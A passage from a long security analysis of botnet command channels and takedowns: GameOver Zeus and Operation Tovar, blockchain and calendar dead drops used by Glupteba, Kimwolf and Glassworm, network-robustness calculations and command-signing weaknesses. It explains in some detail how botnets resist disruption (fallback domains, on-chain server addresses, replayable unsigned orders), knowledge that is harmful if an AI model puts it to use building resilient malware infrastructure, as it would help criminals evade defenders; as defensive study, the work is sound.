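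The top of GameOver Zeus was therefore as centralised as Storm's. Sandee counted up to 27 back ends on the one peer network, each managed by a different person or group, although the operators hardly used some and kept others for testing. Customers logged in through a proxy, so even they didn't know the back ends' real addresses. The group rented its servers from an expensive "bulletproof" host that could replace blocked addresses within a few business days.

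The last layer was a fallback channel. Each week the malware generated 1,000 domain names under .com, .net, .org, .biz, .info and .ru, and a bot that found a working site at one of them downloaded a fresh peer list. Conficker's version C generated 350 times as many names, but the operators of GameOver Zeus needed the fallback only in an emergency. They had used it at least once, after a faulty version could no longer update itself through its peers.

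Accounts differ on what triggered the fallback. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes it as the channel for bots that could not reach any known peers. In the lecture *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*, Andriesse (2018), one of the researchers who attacked the botnet, adds that a bot also turned to the generated names if its peer list had not changed between two rounds of checks. One of two anonymous planners of the takedown told Krebs on Security (2014) that every bot pulled a new list from the generated names about twice a week anyway. The operators changed the bot often, so all three may be right about different versions. In all three accounts, defenders who ignored the generated names would eventually lose the bots they had captured.

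| Layer | What it carried | What defenders left working if they cut only this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Peer network | Settings, program updates and the addresses of proxy bots | Bots still sent stolen data through the proxies they knew, and could get new peers from the generated names |
| Proxy bots | Stolen data and commands | The operator could announce new proxies through the peers |
| Back-end servers | The stored data and the thieves' controls | The host could supply new addresses within days |
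| Generated domain names | New peer lists | All normal traffic |

### Three attempts that did not last

In spring 2012 Microsoft announced legal action against the botnet. Sandee says the action did no harm to the peer-to-peer network and exposed a large amount of intelligence. Many of the criminals then changed their online identities, he says, and researchers lost track of them. Sandee was one of those researchers and had reason to resent the action, but nobody seems to claim that it stopped GameOver Zeus.

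Researchers including Andriesse launched their own attack on 27 April 2012 to fill the bots' peer lists with sinkholes. Each bot identified its peers by an ID as well as an address, and if a known peer appeared at a new address, the bot updated the entry. The researchers therefore posed as known peers that had changed address. A bot would not list the same address twice, so replacing a full list of 50 peers took 50 different addresses. The number of bots contacting a monitor run by CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency team, soon dropped sharply.

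On 10 May the operators responded by flooding the sinkholes with traffic and sending out an update that blacklisted 22 ranges of internet addresses. Bots that still had at least one real peer could get the update and escape. The researchers kept about 20 per cent of the bots, mainly machines behind routers. These bots had only sinkholes in their peer lists, so they never received the update.

The attack also failed to account for the botnet's proxy layer. One of the planners admitted to Krebs on Security that the researchers did not know about it at the time. Even a bot with a completely false peer list could keep sending passwords to the thieves.

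The second attack on the peer lists, which came by early 2013, needed far fewer addresses than the first. The researchers replaced a few entries with sinkholes and changed only the port numbers of the rest. Bots got no answer from the altered entries and deleted them after three rounds of checks, leaving a short list of sinkholes. This would have been harder for the operators to notice, since most of the addresses on an affected list looked unchanged at first.

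To reach a bot behind a router, the researchers got it to contact one of their machines. The machine deliberately failed the bot's test for new peers but kept the path through the router open, and the researchers used that path to change the bot's peer list. To keep bots from noticing that their lists had stopped changing and switching to the fallback, the researchers added decoy peers and swapped them every 30 minutes.

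The attack captured about 97 per cent of the bots, but it failed because some bots recovered through the generated domain names and the proxies kept carrying stolen data and commands.

The operators had also learned from it. Sandee describes a test version of the bot that kept detailed logs of the peer network, which helped the operators work out what researchers were doing. They programmed bots to blacklist any address that sent requests too often. Andriesse calls this an overreaction. A researcher could send a bot many requests that appeared to come from one of its real peers, and the bot would then cut off that peer.

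In June 2013 they also began encrypting each message between bots with the recipient's ID as the key. The researchers' machines kept changing their IDs to avoid detection, so when a bot contacted one of them, the researchers didn't know which of its old IDs the bot had on file, and therefore which key would decrypt the message.

When Krebs asked whether takedowns merely teach criminals to build something better, the planner conceded that the criminals behind GameOver Zeus had studied the failed attacks and the published research and had hardened the botnet. But he thought their additions had made it more complicated than they could secure. He seems to have been right about both. By the summer of 2014, the researchers had spent two and a half years on the botnet and knew about every layer.

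### Operation Tovar

Police and companies called the final attack on the botnet Operation Tovar. It began on Friday 30 May 2014, and the US government announced it the following Monday. By CrowdStrike's account, the operation had to complete three technical tasks within hours: taking over the generated domain names, disrupting the peer network and taking the back-end servers offline.

The defenders had to prepare the domain names first, because bots that lost their peers would turn to them. As with Conficker, researchers computed the names in advance, in one list for .ru and another for the five other endings. A federal court in Pittsburgh ordered registries to redirect the names to a substitute server. Sandee and colleagues report that some registries volunteered and others wanted a court order. A bot that fell back on these names received a peer list that the defenders had prepared, which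 led it back to the sinkhole.

An American court could not give orders to the Russian registry that ran .ru, so it ordered internet providers to block connections to the .ru names. The order bound only providers within the court's reach, and about three-quarters of the infected machines were outside the United States. The rest of the effort depended on persuasion. One planner told Krebs on Security that .ru was "always a challenge", but that it helped that people who run the domain name system know one another.

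CrowdStrike's team then spread a peer list that bots passed to one another. The list kept the operators from adding new peers.

Taking over the proxies also required help from internet providers. Each bot kept a sorted list of up to 20 proxies and used the current one as long as it worked, so adding a defender-run proxy to the list achieved nothing by itself. Providers had to block the real proxies so that bots would give up on them and switch to the defenders' proxies.

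Meanwhile, police targeted the back-end servers. Deputy Attorney General James Cole said that the criminals had set up infrastructure in half a dozen countries (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014). If the servers had stayed up, the operators could have tried to keep control of their bots in the first hours, for instance by sending commands through proxies that the defenders had not yet replaced.

The takedown was imperfectly coordinated. Ukrainian police seized servers on 7 May, about three weeks before the date the Americans wanted, because of the fighting with Russian-backed forces. The botnet kept running, as the table above would suggest when only the back-end servers are hit. Andriesse says that McAfee, one of the companies taking part, almost ruined the attack by leaking information.

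The US government unsealed its charges against Bogachev on 2 June. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* lists 14 counts, including computer hacking, bank fraud and money laundering. Investigators had identified him partly through a mistake outside the botnet itself. Sandee and colleagues show that the same internet address was used to log in to his personal email account and to the administrator's account on the business club's website.

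The announcement lists police forces from 12 countries, including Ukraine, Japan and New Zealand, as well as Europol's cybercrime centre. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike gave technical help, and 13 other companies and organisations assisted, including the domain registry operators Afilias and Neustar and the large internet carrier Level 3. Security researchers alone could have poisoned the peer lists, as they had twice before, but they could not have taken the domain names, blocked the proxies or seized the servers.

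The operators did not fight back, which surprised one of the planners. They had counterattacked within two weeks in 2012, when they still had working proxies, servers and generated domain names. This time they had little left to counterattack with, and the charges against their leader may also have discouraged them.

### What the defenders could and could not do

One planner of the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus told Krebs on Security, "It's not a takedown. It's a takeover." He meant that his team now controlled the routes to the bots, though the malware stayed on the machines. The team couldn't say exactly when it gained control, because nobody can see a whole peer-to-peer botnet at once.

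The defenders could probably have gone further by commanding the bots themselves. Slavik signed updates and proxy announcements, but Andriesse found that the commands sent through the proxies were unsigned, so whoever ran a proxy could in principle command the bots. The lecture discusses remote clean-up as a possibility, but the operation did not use it. Andriesse names legal problems as a major obstacle to attacking botnets in general. Nine years later, the FBI deleted Qakbot from victims' computers.

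The court allowed the FBI to collect the addresses of machines that contacted the substitute servers and share them with national computer emergency teams and internet providers so they could help the owners. The U.S. Department of Justice said investigators never accessed the content of victims' computers or communications.

The operation also dealt with CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, sometimes $700 or more, for the key. The business club had been installing it through GameOver Zeus since 2013. CryptoLocker had to contact a server before it could encrypt anything, and it found that server only through generated domain names. Blocking those names stopped it from encrypting files on newly infected machines, because it had no peer-to-peer network to fall back on. Investigators also intercepted a copy of its database, and in August 2014 two security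 companies used the keys in it to help victims recover their files for free.

One widely repeated figure for CryptoLocker's earnings is probably too high. The Justice Department cited an estimate that CryptoLocker had earned more than $27 million in its first two months, while Sandee puts the total at about $3 million. Analysis of the seized database suggested that 1.3 per cent of roughly 500,000 victims had paid, which at $500 each comes to a little over $3 million. The botnet's bank thefts were much larger. The FBI estimated losses of more than $100 million, and Sandee expects the true figure to be higher because nobody added up the thefts in every country.

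### How many machines

The Justice Department, citing security researchers, estimated that GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. Sandee gives an average of about 200,000 infections active at any one time, not far above the roughly 140,000 IDs that Rossow and colleagues recorded in a day in 2012. The Justice Department's figure could be larger because it also counts computers that were switched off, or that owners had cleaned and criminals had replaced by infecting others.

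CrowdStrike's figure is harder to explain. On 4 June, five days into the operation, the company reported that it had quarantined more than two million machines, and it called this a lower bound. It had counted several IDs at one address as a single machine, to exclude monitoring systems that invent IDs. But that method would not exclude fake bots spread over many addresses, and CrowdStrike itself said that "there is a lot of weird stuff floating around". Two million is ten times Sandee's average, so it is safer to treat it as a count of everything that contacted the sinkhole rather than as a count of infected machines.

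The trend after the takedown is clearer than the total. Within days the Danish firm Heimdal Security counted no new infections, and Cutwail, the spam botnet that had spread GameOver Zeus, had almost stopped sending spam. On 11 July the Justice Department said that infections had fallen by 32 per cent and that nearly all the remaining bots were out of the criminals' control. Slides by Britain's National Crime Agency (2014) show a larger fall in the United Kingdom, where two-thirds fewer addresses reached the sinkhole. The agency also recorded a "massive uptake" of antivirus tools. Britain's publicity may have persuaded more people to clean their computers.

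### The version that came back

When the operation began, the authorities warned that the criminals might regain control within two weeks. Nothing appeared until five weeks later, when Malcovery, a security company that analyses spam, found emails spreading a program for a new botnet. The program shared about 90 per cent of its code with GameOver Zeus.

The new version, which researchers called newGOZ, had no peer network. It relied on generated domain names, 1,000 a day in one variant and 10,000 in another, and used fast flux to hide its servers. Its developers had given up the most sophisticated part of the old botnet and returned to methods from before September 2011. By 25 July researchers had counted 8,494 infected machines, about 4 per cent of the old botnet's usual size.

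None of this helped the operators recover the original bots. The two programs computed different domain names, so the old bots would never have looked for the new servers, and Malcovery reported that the original network was still locked down. Malcovery thought newGOZ was a serious attempt to start again, while Sandee thinks Slavik was more likely giving away the source code as a distraction. Sandee says newGOZ was active only briefly before it disappeared completely, which fits both explanations equally well.

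In a lecture four years later, Andriesse described GameOver Zeus as "down for good" and called the operation the first takedown of a true peer-to-peer botnet. The second claim is debatable, because the thieves still collected their data on central servers, and seizing those servers helped the operation succeed.

In February 2015 the US government offered $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest, and it was still looking for him in 2024. Fox-IT had found that some of the botnet's back ends searched victims' computers for secret documents, including material about foreign intelligence services in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine. Sandee mentions speculation that this is one reason Bogachev has escaped arrest. There is no public proof that Russia protected him in return for these searches, and it does not normally extradite its citizens anyway.

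## Commands published through blockchains and public services

Defenders blocked GameOver Zeus's fallback channel largely with the help of domain name registries. Some later operators have their bots look for a server's address in a place that has no registry, such as a public blockchain, or in one where the address is a harmless-looking entry among millions, such as an online calendar. Security researchers call such a place a dead drop, after the hiding spots where spies leave messages without meeting.

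A blockchain is a public list of transactions that many independent machines copy and extend together. Each new block of transactions includes a hash of the block before it, so if someone alters or deletes an old entry, the other machines reject the change. Many blockchains let people attach a short note to a transaction. The sender signs each transaction with the secret key of their account, or wallet.

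Suppose an operator's server is at address A. He makes a tiny payment from his wallet with A encoded in the note. His bots watch that wallet, find the transaction, decode the note and connect to A. When police seize that server, he rents another at address B and sends another payment with B in the note, and the bots move to B at their next check. Only someone with the wallet's secret key can post from it, and no company can delete the posts.

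The note about A stays on the blockchain permanently, but it now leads to a dead server. Hosting companies can still switch off the server at B, carriers can block it and police can seize it, as they can with any central server. A researcher who extracts the wallet's address from one captured bot can also read the notes, and so learns each new server address as soon as the bots do.

### Glupteba

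Glupteba stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency on infected computers and routed strangers' traffic through them. According to Security Affairs' *Glupteba botnet is back*, it had existed since at least 2011 and included more than a million Windows PCs in December 2021. Its operators spread it through pirated software and pay-per-install schemes. When a server went offline, the bots searched the Bitcoin blockchain for transactions linked to the operators' wallets. Such a transaction can carry up to 80 bytes of arbitrary data, enough for an encrypted server address, according to The Hacker News (2022).

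Google and other internet companies disrupted the Glupteba botnet in December 2021, and Google sued its alleged operators in New York. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Google files groundbreaking civil suit to disrupt massive botnet* (2021), describes the blockchain as a backup that made Glupteba extremely difficult to disrupt for long. Google also said in its complaint, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Shuts Down Glupteba Botnet, Sues Operators* (2021), that it could not eradicate the botnet entirely without neutralising the blockchain part.

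SecurityWeek reports that two of the men Google was suing, Starovikov and Filippov, offered to provide information about the botnet's Bitcoin addresses if Google paid each of them $1 million and did not report them to the police. Google treated the offer as attempted extortion and told the police.

A new campaign began in June 2022, six months after the disruption. The security company Nozomi Networks examined 1,500 copies of the malware and found 15 Bitcoin addresses from four campaigns, according to SC Media's *Glupteba malware reemerges in widespread campaign*. The newest campaign used more Bitcoin addresses than the earlier ones and ten times as many servers hidden behind Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that conceals where a server is. The operators evidently worried about their servers as well as their notices. Because the blockchain's record is permanent, Nozomi could also trace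 campaigns that had ended long before.

Google later said that the operators had resumed activity on some non-Google platforms and on internet-connected devices, but that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78 per cent. That figure is Google's assessment of its own operation. Still, a fall near that size is hard to explain if the blockchain was a complete backup, because one transaction should have brought back every bot that was online. The fall may also have come from owners cleaning their machines or from Google cutting off the supply of new infections. Nozomi's counts can't settle the question because they cover copies of the program, not the machines running it.

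Other criminals copied the method. The Chinese group XLab described one such botnet, Smargaft, in APNIC's *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024). Smargaft kept its server addresses on the Binance Smart Chain in a smart contract, a small program stored on a blockchain. The owner of such a contract can update the values it holds, so bots can keep checking the same place for new addresses.

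### Kimwolf

Kimwolf's operators turned to a blockchain after defenders kept disabling their domains. *Kimwolf Exposed* (2025) reports that XLab took over one domain on 1 December 2025 and saw up to 1.83 million IP addresses a day contact it. Somebody else disabled another domain on 4 December. Two days later XLab found a version of the bot with six new domains, and by 10 December somebody had disabled Kimwolf's new domain as well. On 12 December the operators boasted that they had "100s of servers" and switched to the Ethereum Name Service.

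The Ethereum Name Service lets people register names ending in .eth on the Ethereum blockchain and attach text records to them. Kimwolf's operators put a disguised server address in one of these records. If they lose the server, they only need to edit the record, and bots that look up the name will get the new address. XLab concludes that nobody can block this channel.

A Kimwolf bot accepts a server only after the server signs a message with the operators' key. After its takeover, XLab could therefore count the bots that contacted its server but could not give them orders. The same limit would apply to the new channel.

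The new lookup solved the problem of lost names, but the operators still had to keep servers running. The March 2026 seizures and Lumen's blocking hit those servers directly, so it didn't matter where the bots had read the addresses.

Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found a later version on 3 February 2026 that also carried a backup address inside Tor. Unit 42 says the developers added this in direct response to the December takedowns. Researchers still traced the servers behind this version. CyberScoop reports that four of the servers shared a login key and were in one network registered in Saint Petersburg. An American court order would be of little use there, but carriers elsewhere can still block the servers' addresses.

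### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm's operators combined several dead drops. They targeted software developers, whose computers hold passwords for code repositories and cloud services. Those passwords give access to programs many other people install. The campaign had begun by early 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). The operators published fake add-ons for popular code editors, disguised as time trackers and code formatters, and slipped malicious code into packages that developers routinely download. They used stolen passwords to alter more than 300 repositories on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The malware ran on Windows, macOS and Linux and gave the operators remote control.

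The add-ons first appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for such tools, in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Open VSX Extension Clones Linked to GlassWorm Malware*. The operators hid code from human readers by writing it in invisible characters. OODA Loop's *GlassWorm Malware Returns to Open VSX, Emerges on GitHub* reports that three new add-ons appeared within weeks of an earlier clean-up and that users downloaded them about 10,000 times. It also reports that Koi Security, another company tracking the malware, got into the server that the blockchain notice led bots to, and found passwords stolen from victims in several regions.

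Three of Glassworm's four channels told bots where to go next, and the fourth delivered the malware.

| Channel | What bots found there | Who runs it | What is public about how defenders cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on Solana, a blockchain | Encoded server addresses | Many independent machines | CrowdStrike spoke of a "takeover" of several wallets |
| BitTorrent's distributed hash table | Settings stored under the operators' public keys | The computers of BitTorrent users | Apparently an Eclipse attack |
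| Google Calendar | Encoded server paths in event titles | Google | Google took part in the operation |
| Rented servers | The malware itself | Commercial hosting companies | CrowdStrike says only that it disrupted them |

CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver acted against all four channels at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. CrowdStrike says that if it had taken down only one, the operators could have quickly rebuilt through the others. Defenders had learned this from GameOver Zeus, whose operators had used its fallback to regain bots after the second attack on its peer lists.

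### What CrowdStrike disclosed

CrowdStrike calls the Solana notes immutable and says nobody can take them offline by conventional means. It also says it disrupted all four channels and that every infected machine now contacts an address CrowdStrike runs, but it does not explain what it did about the notes.

iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* adds a little. It reports that CrowdStrike appears to have used an Eclipse attack on the hash table, placing its own nodes around the entries the bots were looking for, and that the company declined to give details. It also reports the "takeover" of the wallets. iTnews asked whether this meant capturing their secret keys, and seems to have had no answer. (The article has CrowdStrike responding to the question, but it gives no reply, so the word "not" has probably dropped out.)

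If defenders did capture the keys, they could have signed a newer note with the address of a sinkhole, and the bots would have followed it without anyone deleting the old notes. This would fit CrowdStrike's statement that the machines now call its own address, though defenders could also have redirected them through the calendar or the rented servers.

An Eclipse attack seems more feasible against commands stored in BitTorrent's table. The attack failed against Storm because Overnet scattered copies of each entry across the whole table, but BitTorrent keeps an entry on the machines closest to its key, so a defender can surround that key with its own nodes. The defender must keep those nodes in place for as long as bots keep searching, much as the Conficker Working Group had to keep blocking domain names.

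CrowdStrike's claim that infected machines can no longer receive new instructions depends heavily on what happened to the wallets. If the operators can still sign transactions from a wallet that the bots check, they can post a new server address at any time. If defenders obtained the wallets' keys, they would have to obtain new ones for each future botnet, whereas a method that did not need the keys could be used against every botnet that uses Solana in the same way.

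The legal basis for the Glassworm operation is also unclear. CrowdStrike presents the operation as proof that defenders can act "without requiring years of judicial process". It credits "law enforcement authority" but doesn't name a police force or court in its account. By comparison, Operation Tovar needed a court order to take GameOver Zeus's domain names.

CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain* says the disruption "slowed the attackers' ability to scale", a more modest claim than CrowdStrike's own headline. CrowdStrike did not say how many machines were infected, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the botnet it captured. Computer Weekly's *Glassworm botnet that targeted OS devs smashed to pieces* notes that CrowdStrike also did not link Glassworm to any publicly known attack on the software supply chain.

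### Whether Glassworm returned

The best evidence of a return comes from the software-security company Socket. On 9 and 10 June, two weeks after the takedown, one account uploaded two malicious add-ons to Open VSX. They copied the names, version numbers and descriptions of a real colour theme and a real academic debugging tool, neither updated for years. Edwards (2026, *GlassWASM*) took the hidden program apart and found that it read a server's address from notes on Solana.

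Edwards attributes the add-ons to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence, which seems about right. The notes had the same unusual format as Glassworm's, with the message's length written before the message, and the program hid its instructions in a similar way. But the program was written in a different language and used a new wallet and a new server. Earlier reports had already described Glassworm's methods, so an imitator could have copied them.

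The blockchain dates make it less likely that somebody built this in response to the takedown. The earliest note in the new wallet is from 23 May, three days before CrowdStrike acted, and the owner posted the same server name again on 4 June. If this was the same developer, he was already using a second wallet when defenders disrupted the first ones, and it survived the takedown.

The new server was not delivering malware when Socket checked it, two days after the add-ons were published, and Open VSX removed both soon after Socket reported them. Edwards suggests that the operator may have noticed the researchers, or that the server may answer only selected victims. Socket found a probable attempt to start again with new victims, not evidence that the operators had recovered the machines infected before 26 May.

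### Relying on other people's networks

No company controls Ethereum, so XLab's statement that nobody can block Kimwolf's channel is right about the record stored there. But a cheap TV box has no room for a copy of the blockchain, so a bot reads the record through a gateway, a server that somebody runs to answer requests for blockchain data. Unit 42 found the addresses of five public gateways written into the later version of Kimwolf, which turns to Tor only if all five fail. The add-ons that Socket examined used one public Solana gateway, and their code made them wait when the gateway refused requests because there were too many.

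The company behind a gateway could refuse requests about one wallet or name and still serve everyone else. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it asked any gateway company to do this. Blocking an entire gateway is much harder to justify, because many legitimate programs depend on it. Edwards lists the Solana gateway among the signs of infection but marks it as an address that companies should not block. He recommends that they look for programs that read a blockchain without any reason to, and that they keep checking the wallet's latest note to block each new server. A company can do that for its developers' computers, but few people monitor the traffic of a TV box at home.

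Google Calendar is a weaker place to hide commands, because Google can delete an entry or close the account that made it. According to Techzine's *CrowdStrike takes down Glassworm botnet*, John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group confirmed that Google took part in the takedown and said it was working with partners to act more forcefully against attackers who abuse its services. The operators also needed Open VSX and GitHub to reach new victims, and the organisations that run them can remove malicious files once somebody reports them.

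Operators have kept adding services in case they lose one. Security Affairs' *Dysphoria Botnet Uses Blockchain Domains to Hide C2 Infrastructure* (2026) describes a botnet that looks up names on both Ethereum and Solana. XLab has tracked Dysphoria since early 2026 and puts its size at more than 200,000 bots. Its operators have also begun turning infected machines into relays in front of their servers, as Storm's operators did in 2007.

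## Speed, survival and authority compared across the designs

Kimwolf's and Dysphoria's operators moved their address lookups to blockchains but kept their servers, which can set thousands of bots to work at the same moment. Sality's operator had no command server to lose, but his orders spread far more slowly. Operators tend to give up coordination when they gain resilience, but the two are only loosely linked, because speed depends more on how often bots check for orders than on the shape of the network, and no network shape protects an operator who loses control of his signing key.

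### The comparison of 2005

*The Zombie Roundup* (Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson, 2005) compared three botnet designs at a time when most known bots received their commands through IRC. The first two were the central server and the peer-to-peer network. In the third, called random, no bot knows of more than one other bot. A bot with a message to send encrypts it, tries random internet addresses until it finds another bot, and passes the message on.

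| Property | Central server | Peer-to-peer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low | Medium | Low |
| Ease of detection | Medium | Low | High |
| Delay | Low | Medium | High |
| Survivability | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments. Cooke and colleagues put unprotected Windows computers online and recorded what infected them, but they did not test how the three designs performed. Nugache and Storm appeared after their paper.

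The designs can be ordered by how many other machines' addresses each machine holds. A central server has a record of every bot, so a defender who captures it gets the full list, as the FBI did with Qakbot's database. A captured Kelihos bot revealed at most 250 addresses, and a bot in the random design would reveal at most one.

Conficker's version C came closest to the random design, since its bots found one another by scanning. This fits the design's rating for detection, because researchers expected the scanning to reveal infected machines. No large botnet seems to have relied on random contact alone, so nobody has tested the high rating for survivability.

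Staff at five large network providers told Cooke and colleagues that botnets of 80,000 to 140,000 machines had given way to ones with a few hundred or a few thousand, which were harder to detect and may have been easier to sell or rent. Broadband had made small botnets powerful enough, since a few hundred home connections sending 1 megabit per second each could fill a large company's 155-megabit link. An operator with twenty equal botnets loses only a twentieth of his machines when defenders seize one server, though he has to command each botnet separately. Botnets later grew again, and those of March 2026 included millions of devices.

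### What it takes to break a network apart

In *A Taxonomy of Botnet Structures* (2007), Dagon, Gu and colleagues proposed ways to measure a botnet's usefulness to its operator. The largest connected part is the biggest group of bots that can still pass messages to one another, so its size is the number of bots an operator can use together. Path length is the number of hops a message needs between two bots. Transitivity, their measure of redundancy, is the chance that two machines linked to the same third machine are also linked to each other. If they are, messages can still pass between them when the third machine fails.

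A central-server botnet is a star network, in which the server connects every bot and any two bots are two hops apart. Without the server, no two bots are connected.

In a network whose links are random, the breaking point depends on the average number of links per machine, *c*. An order keeps spreading only if each machine that receives it can pass it on, on average, to more than one other. If defenders remove a fraction *f* of the machines at random, each remaining machine keeps about *c*(1 − *f*) links. The network falls apart when that number drops to one, which happens at

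*f* = 1 − 1/*c*

Defenders have to remove 90 per cent of the machines if each has ten links, and half if each has two. The figures below are for 8,000 machines with ten links each.

| Share removed at random | Links left per machine | Largest connected part, as a share of the remaining machines | Typical path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Nearly 100% | 4 hops |
| 50% | 5 | 99% | 5 hops |
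| 80% | 2 | 80% | 11 hops |
| 90% | 1 | Close to zero | – |

The network slows down well before it breaks. After defenders have removed 80% of the machines, most of the rest can still get orders, but over nearly three times as many hops. Rossow and colleagues similarly note that removing very popular peers can greatly increase the time an order takes to spread, even if it cuts no peers off.

Defenders do much better if they can choose which machines to remove, because most bots in a real botnet can't pass anything on. In the earlier example of 1,000 bots, 200 were reachable and each bot listed ten of those. If a defender cleans 200 machines at random, about 40 of them will be reachable peers, and the chance that a given bot loses all ten of its contacts is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If the defender instead cleans the 200 reachable peers, none of the other 800 bots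 can get orders.

He doesn't need to remove all 200. Removing 180 leaves each bot with one live contact on average, which is the breaking point in the formula. About a third of the bots would have no live contacts. Removing a targeted 18 per cent of the machines therefore has the same effect as removing 90 per cent at random.

But the defender still has to remove 90% of the reachable peers quickly, because the remaining ones keep distributing new addresses. In Sality's larger network in 2012, that would have meant taking about 7,400 computers in many countries offline at nearly the same time.

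In the models of Dagon and colleagues, targeted responses are particularly effective against scale-free botnets, in which a few machines have very many links and most have few. An operator can make such a botnet more robust only by giving up some transitivity, and the researchers found no structural way to avoid this trade-off.

Sality and ZeroAccess don't seem to have had this weakness. *On the resilience of P2P-based botnet graphs* (2016) reports a two-week crawl of both, which found that the bots were densely interconnected, with short paths between them, and that the networks held up well against targeted attacks and machines joining and leaving. This is compatible with Dagon and colleagues' finding, which applies to networks that depend on a few hubs. But a crawler finds only the reachable peers in Sality, so the 2016 result is evidence that Sality did not depend on a few hubs, but doesn't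 show how much it depended on its reachable peers as a group.

All these calculations assume that defenders remove machines. In the takedowns of Kelihos, GameOver Zeus and Sality, defenders left the infected machines running and changed the entries on the machines' peer lists. Sality resisted the simulated removal of machines in 2016, but ten years later it lost its command channel while its bots were still running.

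*Analysis of Peer-to-Peer Botnet Attacks and Defenses*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, reaches what it calls a counter-intuitive conclusion: a botnet that publishes its commands in a file-sharing network's index is as easy or as hard to defend against as one with a central server, if defenders can fill that index with false entries. Defenders flood a few known keys instead of shutting down a few known servers. This works only where outsiders can publish under the operator's keys, as they could in Storm. A botnet's survival thus depends on who can change the information its bots rely on, as well as on how many links they have.

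### How long an order takes

Suppose a botnet has about 8,000 relays, close to the number of reachable peers in Sality's larger network in 2012. Each relay checks ten others, picked at random, every 40 minutes. If the operator places an order on one relay, about ten relays will get it from that one, about 100 will get it from those ten, and so on. Four hops would be enough for 10,000 relays, so the order needs about four hops to spread through the network.

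If relays check at random moments, the wait at each hop ranges from zero to 40 minutes and averages 20. A four-hop route takes 80 minutes on average and 160 at most.

| How bots get the order | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Central server, connection always open | A second or two | A few seconds |
| Central server, bots check every 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Relays checking every 40 minutes, four hops | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |
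| Relays checking every 30 seconds, four hops | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The estimate assumes that every relay stays online and answers, and that the order follows one fixed route. It also ignores overlap between routes, which puts about a quarter of the relays five hops from the start and makes their longest possible delay 200 minutes. But an order reaches each relay by the quickest of many routes, which is usually faster than the one with the fewest hops. Allowing for this lowers the average to about 50 minutes, with nearly every relay reached within 80. Bots behind routers check the same relays in the same way, so they get the order just as fast.

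An order therefore takes perhaps two to four times as long to spread through a peer-to-peer botnet as through a central one whose bots check equally often. The difference is larger between bots that check every 40 minutes and bots that hold a connection open, which receive orders several hundred times faster. Waledac's bots contacted their peers every 30 seconds, and at that interval the same 8,000 relays could pass an order around in a minute or two.

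Frequent checks would put a heavy load on the relays, though. In Sality's network, about 110 addresses contacted the researchers' sensor for each address that answered their crawler. If every relay served 110 bots, and each bot checked ten relays, a relay would receive 1,100 contacts per round. A home computer acting as a relay would then receive about one contact every two seconds if bots checked every 40 minutes, and 37 a second if they checked every 30 seconds. The true load would be lower, because bots that change addresses inflate the figure of 110, but an owner or internet provider might notice even a tenth of that traffic.

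Relays could also forward orders immediately, as Nugache's bots did. But Wang and colleagues note that this can be slow or stop partway where some bots have few neighbours, and most bots behind routers would still have to request their orders.

The delay would have ruined Aisuru's one-minute attacks, but it mattered little to Sality's operator, who mostly wanted his bots to install a program that would run for months.

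Slow delivery doesn't prevent bots from acting together either, if the operator can plan ahead. Conficker's version C bots were all programmed to start looking up generated domain names on 1 April 2009, so they needed no message that morning. Delay mainly hurts an operator who has to react. When researchers attacked GameOver Zeus in 2012, its operators took nearly two weeks to respond, so the hours an update needed to spread made little difference. In 2014 the defenders had planned to take over every route within hours, and a slow network left the operators less time to save any bots.

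### Who could give orders

Peer-to-peer operators spread the work of relaying orders over thousands of machines, but most kept sole authority to issue them. Rossow and colleagues examined how twelve versions of peer-to-peer bots protected their commands.

| Botnet | Length of the signing key | Could an outsider resend an old order? |
|---|---|---|
| Nugache | 4,096 bits | Yes |
| Kelihos, versions 1 to 3 | 2,048 bits | No |
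| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 2,048 bits | Yes |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,048 bits | No |
| Sality, version 3 | 1,024 bits | No |
| ZeroAccess v2 | 1,024 bits | No |
| ZeroAccess v1 | 512 bits | Yes |
| Storm, Waledac and Miner | No signature | Yes, and could also write new ones |

Nine of the twelve versions signed their orders, including every version still active in November 2012. All but Miner also encrypted their traffic, but encryption alone did not stop outsiders from giving orders, because researchers could extract the keys from a captured bot. Waledac used a strong standard cipher, but its bots could not verify that an order came from the operator.

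A signature shows who wrote an order but not when. Nugache, Zeus and the first version of ZeroAccess didn't mark each order as new, so an outsider could record one and send it again later, but couldn't change it. The first ZeroAccess key was also short. Mathematicians had factored a number of that size in 1999, and factoring the number in the public key is enough to work out the secret key. Rossow and colleagues don't report that anyone did this to ZeroAccess, and the second version used a key twice as long.

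The three families with no central servers, Nugache, Sality and ZeroAccess, all signed their orders. Of the five that kept some servers, only Kelihos and Zeus did. With eight families this could be chance, but it makes sense because a bot that gets its orders from strangers' computers needs proof that they are genuine, while one that connects to a known server can trust whatever it receives, as Bredolab's bots did when Dutch police took over their servers. The botnets with no central servers were therefore among those that depended most on a single secret, the private signing key.

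GameOver Zeus was a partial exception, because its updates were signed but the commands sent through its proxies were not. Rossow and colleagues suggested in 2013 that when a botnet does sign its commands, police might sometimes capture the equipment the operator uses to create them and then order the bots to clean up. Something like this may have happened to Mozi.

### Mozi, 2019 to 2023

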